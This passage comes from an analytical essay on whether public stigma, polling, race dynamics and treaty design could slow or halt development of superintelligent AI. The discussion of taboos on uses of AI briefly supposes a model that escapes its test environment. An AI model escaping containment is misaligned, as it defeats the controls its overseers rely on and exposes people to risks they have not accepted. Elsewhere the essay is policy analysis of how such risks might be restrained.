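Stigma might work without a precise threshold, because it can attach to an industry or a kind of job. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in a 2023 essay that a moral backlash could slow AI sooner than formal regulation could. If the public came to regard the developers of advanced AI as reckless or even evil, talented graduates might avoid the field, investors might withdraw, and other businesses might refuse to deal with AI companies. Politicians would then find it easier to pass strict laws. Miller thinks once people see a question as moral, they are much less willing to weigh pros and cons.

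Stigma could affect the early stages of development that inspectors have trouble seeing, because it discourages the people who do the work, and even a secret training run needs engineers. It is less effective when those people cannot safely leave, as was the case for scientists in the Soviet biological programme who found their work disgusting. An engineer in California can resign and find another well-paid job, so stigma would have more effect there than in a country where the government controlled the researchers.

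AI Impacts, an American research group, has studied technologies that people chose not to pursue despite strong incentives. Its examples include nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These cases are evidence against the view that somebody always builds whatever is profitable. But researchers who look for abandoned technologies will find cases where restraint worked, and one country can accept a technology that others reject, as France did when it built dozens of nuclear power stations. Restraint by only some countries may not help if a single superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

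Polls suggest that the public would sympathise with a campaign against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. In January 2025 YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. Sixty percent supported outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

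The wording affects what these figures mean. The American total combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who would never accept it. The larger British majority supports a rule that would restrict release but not training. Campaign groups commissioned both polls, and Finke notes there is little data from most other countries.

Neither result shows how people would answer if a ban had an obvious drawback, such as delaying a cancer treatment. In the surveys on nuclear weapons, many Americans who preferred conventional weapons changed their minds when a nuclear strike seemed more likely to succeed. Opposition to superintelligence may be just as conditional. Most people have also never had to decide what they think of somebody who works on it, and people can disapprove of a technology without disapproving of a neighbour's job developing it.

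### Prestige, benefits and rivals

Developing frontier AI brings money and admiration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's stock market launch in November as record-breaking. A government can also boast about building a leading AI model, whereas it has to hide building nerve gas. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with weapons that governments have managed to control, and includes reputation among eight ways in which AI is harder to restrain.

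Prestige can fade, though often slowly. Fritz Haber won a Nobel Prize soon after the First World War for his work on fertiliser, despite his part in gas warfare. About a century later, Britain imposed sanctions on Russian chemists for research on nerve agents. Disgust at the use of gas took decades to affect the reputations of the people who made it. AI would have to acquire a stigma much faster if developers are close to automating their own research.

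The benefits of AI are also much larger than those of blinding lasers or mirror bacteria, and many more people share them. Amodei says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A campaign that called all AI development shameful would have to persuade people to give up AI tools they use and benefits they hope for.

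Campaigners can answer that they need to stigmatise only superintelligence. The draft treaty would let hospitals keep their existing AI systems, much as biologists who gave up mirror bacteria kept mirror molecules. This is probably the best version of the argument for a ban, but permitted work is harder to separate from forbidden work in AI than in mirror biology. The same staff use the same chips and methods to build a better medical assistant and to move closer to superintelligence. Companies can also truthfully say that each new model will help somebody.

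Frontier AI has had no founding disaster comparable to Ypres or Hiroshima. The nearest event was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which involved stolen credentials and would be hard to build a lasting taboo on. Some news coverage connected the break-in with the employees' letter, including a caption in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the letter doesn't mention it.

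People may not need a disaster to turn against a technology. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them widely, and biologists renounced mirror bacteria before any existed. But the lasers and the bacteria offered little profit, and people may need a more vivid reason to give up a technology as valuable as AI. Even a disaster is not always enough, since the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. With superintelligence, the worry is that the first disaster might be too large to learn from.

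The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Dasdan describes this as a game in which each player does better by racing, although all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Suppose there are ten companies. A company that races gains 3 units but makes every company, including itself, lose 1, so racing leaves it 2 units better off than not racing, whatever the others do. If all ten race, each gains 3 and loses 10, so each ends up 7 units worse off than if nobody had raced.

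Stigma could change this result by damaging the reputation of any company that races. In this example, each company would do better by holding back if the damage were worth more than 2 units to it. But the stigma would have to affect every company. A company that didn't care about its reputation would still gain 2 units by racing, and the nine that held back would each lose 1.

Stigma is likely to be uneven in this way. The Soviet Union encouraged the early campaigns against nuclear weapons because public opinion would restrain the Americans more. A moral campaign against AI might slow down the companies whose staff and customers care about it and leave development to others. Even within one country, the most worried engineers would probably quit first, leaving the work to those who cared least about the danger.

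The problem may be less hopeless than Dasdan suggests, for two reasons. First, companies can slow down without stopping, and a small delay would hurt them less than a complete halt. Second, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if they are patient and can observe each other. Dasdan doubts that AI meets these conditions, but evaluators inside the companies would at least help with observation. His main test case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. That shows how quickly restraint can collapse between enemies at war, but it is weaker evidence about companies that share investors, employees and a government.

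Stigma could also make AI companies more secretive, a drawback its supporters seldom discuss. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence about how fast their models were improving, and Anthropic let outsiders examine its data. If such disclosures brought disgrace, companies would have a good reason to stop making them. Soviet scientists had nobody to show their work to, but outsiders can still see some of what happens inside AI companies. A backlash could reduce that visibility before it slowed frontier development.

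### Signs of stigma in 2026

There is little direct evidence that stigma is holding back AI development. The best-documented changes are calls for caution from people who still develop AI. Like the warning about mirror bacteria, the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from experts speaking up about their own field. But Kate Adamala gave up her attempt to make a mirror cell, whereas most of the letter's leading signatories kept trying to build more capable AI. The letter may have made it more respectable to worry about the pace of AI progress without discrediting those who contribute to it.

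Recruitment offers some evidence that reputation matters. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. But Amodei is an employer with an interest in looking responsible, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Even if Amodei is right, these recruits are choosing between AI companies, while Miller's argument depends on them avoiding frontier development altogether.

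Investors did not punish Anthropic for slowing down. On 30 November, the day it announced the waiting period and the delay to its next model, its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, at $98.85. The week before, they had fallen below their launch price of $83. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reported the rise. One morning's trading proves very little, but it weakens the assumption that investors will always penalise a cautious company. The rise is not a sign of stigma, because investors who found AI development disgraceful would have been selling the shares.

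Nolan also describes growing criticism of Anthropic from people concerned with AI safety, whom the company once considered among its closest allies. This criticism is closer to the pressure Miller had in mind. Anthropic was at least willing to accept some disadvantage to answer its critics, though it adopted a much shorter wait than the one Amodei recommends that the law require of everyone.

Governments have not treated frontier development as shameful. In *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, White described policymakers' reactions to Amodei's September essay as mixed, although other major developers supported it. Amodei credits the White House with endorsing evaluators inside companies and setting up a hotline to China for reporting incidents. Both measures are ways to manage frontier development, which the US and Chinese governments want to continue.

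Scientific American reported that sceptics saw an earlier Anthropic warning as a business strategy, since it came days after the company had filed to sell shares to the public. The sceptics may be partly right, but self-interested warnings can still contribute to a norm, as the chemical companies' exaggerations about gas did after the First World War. AI companies could likewise lose control of the fears they have encouraged.

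### Taboos on using AI

Governments have found it easier to discuss norms on particular uses of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks on autonomous weapons have made less progress, but they also concern an identifiable act.

These proposals are as clear as earlier norms on use. They are also less restrictive than a limit on development, since an army could keep its AI systems as long as a person made certain decisions. Russia and the United States still resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests that it would be much harder to get them to limit development of the underlying technology.

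A taboo on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could be very valuable, and it would not require anyone to measure a training run. But it would do nothing about a model that escaped its test environment. A norm against a use might indirectly affect development if it removed the main reason for building a system, as happened with the rifle-mounted laser. But there would still be too many other reasons to build general-purpose AI.

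### When a ban would end

Most proposals for a ban on superintelligence are meant to be temporary. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting its prohibition but doesn't explain how anyone would judge whether they had been met. Finke examined nuclear, biological and environmental agreements and found that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. The omission is understandable for biological weapons, which governments hoped never to see again, but many supporters of a ban on superintelligence hope that people will eventually build it safely.

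Finke judges possible conditions mainly by how accurately they would track the danger, but also by whether everyone could verify that the condition had been met, whether countries would keep enough control over their own policy, and whether similar rules have worked before. These aims conflict. For example, a fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but the danger might be just as great on that date, and companies that expected the ban to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race.

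A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, and the draft treaty would first require an established consensus that methods of controlling superintelligence work. But governments might not trust a council to weigh unemployment against extinction, or to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies would also have a strong incentive to influence it. Finke considers giving the council narrower technical problems, such as whether researchers can mathematically prove that an AI system meets certain safety requirements. A proof would be easier to check than a forecast, but it would cover only the requirements someone had thought to write down.

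Testing is a further difficulty, because scientists would have to show that a superintelligence was safe before building it, using only theory and experiments with weaker systems. Scientists have used the same kind of inference to argue against creating mirror bacteria, but here they would be using it to justify going ahead.

Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken roughly that long, so members would have some time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The notice period is shorter than in most treaties and would let an impatient government leave easily. Finke accepts this because governments might otherwise refuse to join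 or break the agreement.

A ban that ends once certain conditions are met is easier to accept but harder to turn into a taboo. Scientists agreed to hold back from heritable genome editing largely because it was unsafe, and companies began to promote it again as the methods improved. AI developers would have an even greater incentive to announce that they had met the conditions. A taboo would withstand that pressure better, since people who regard an activity as unthinkable don't keep checking whether it is safe. But a taboo could also outlast the danger and keep people from benefits that most supporters of a temporary ban still want.
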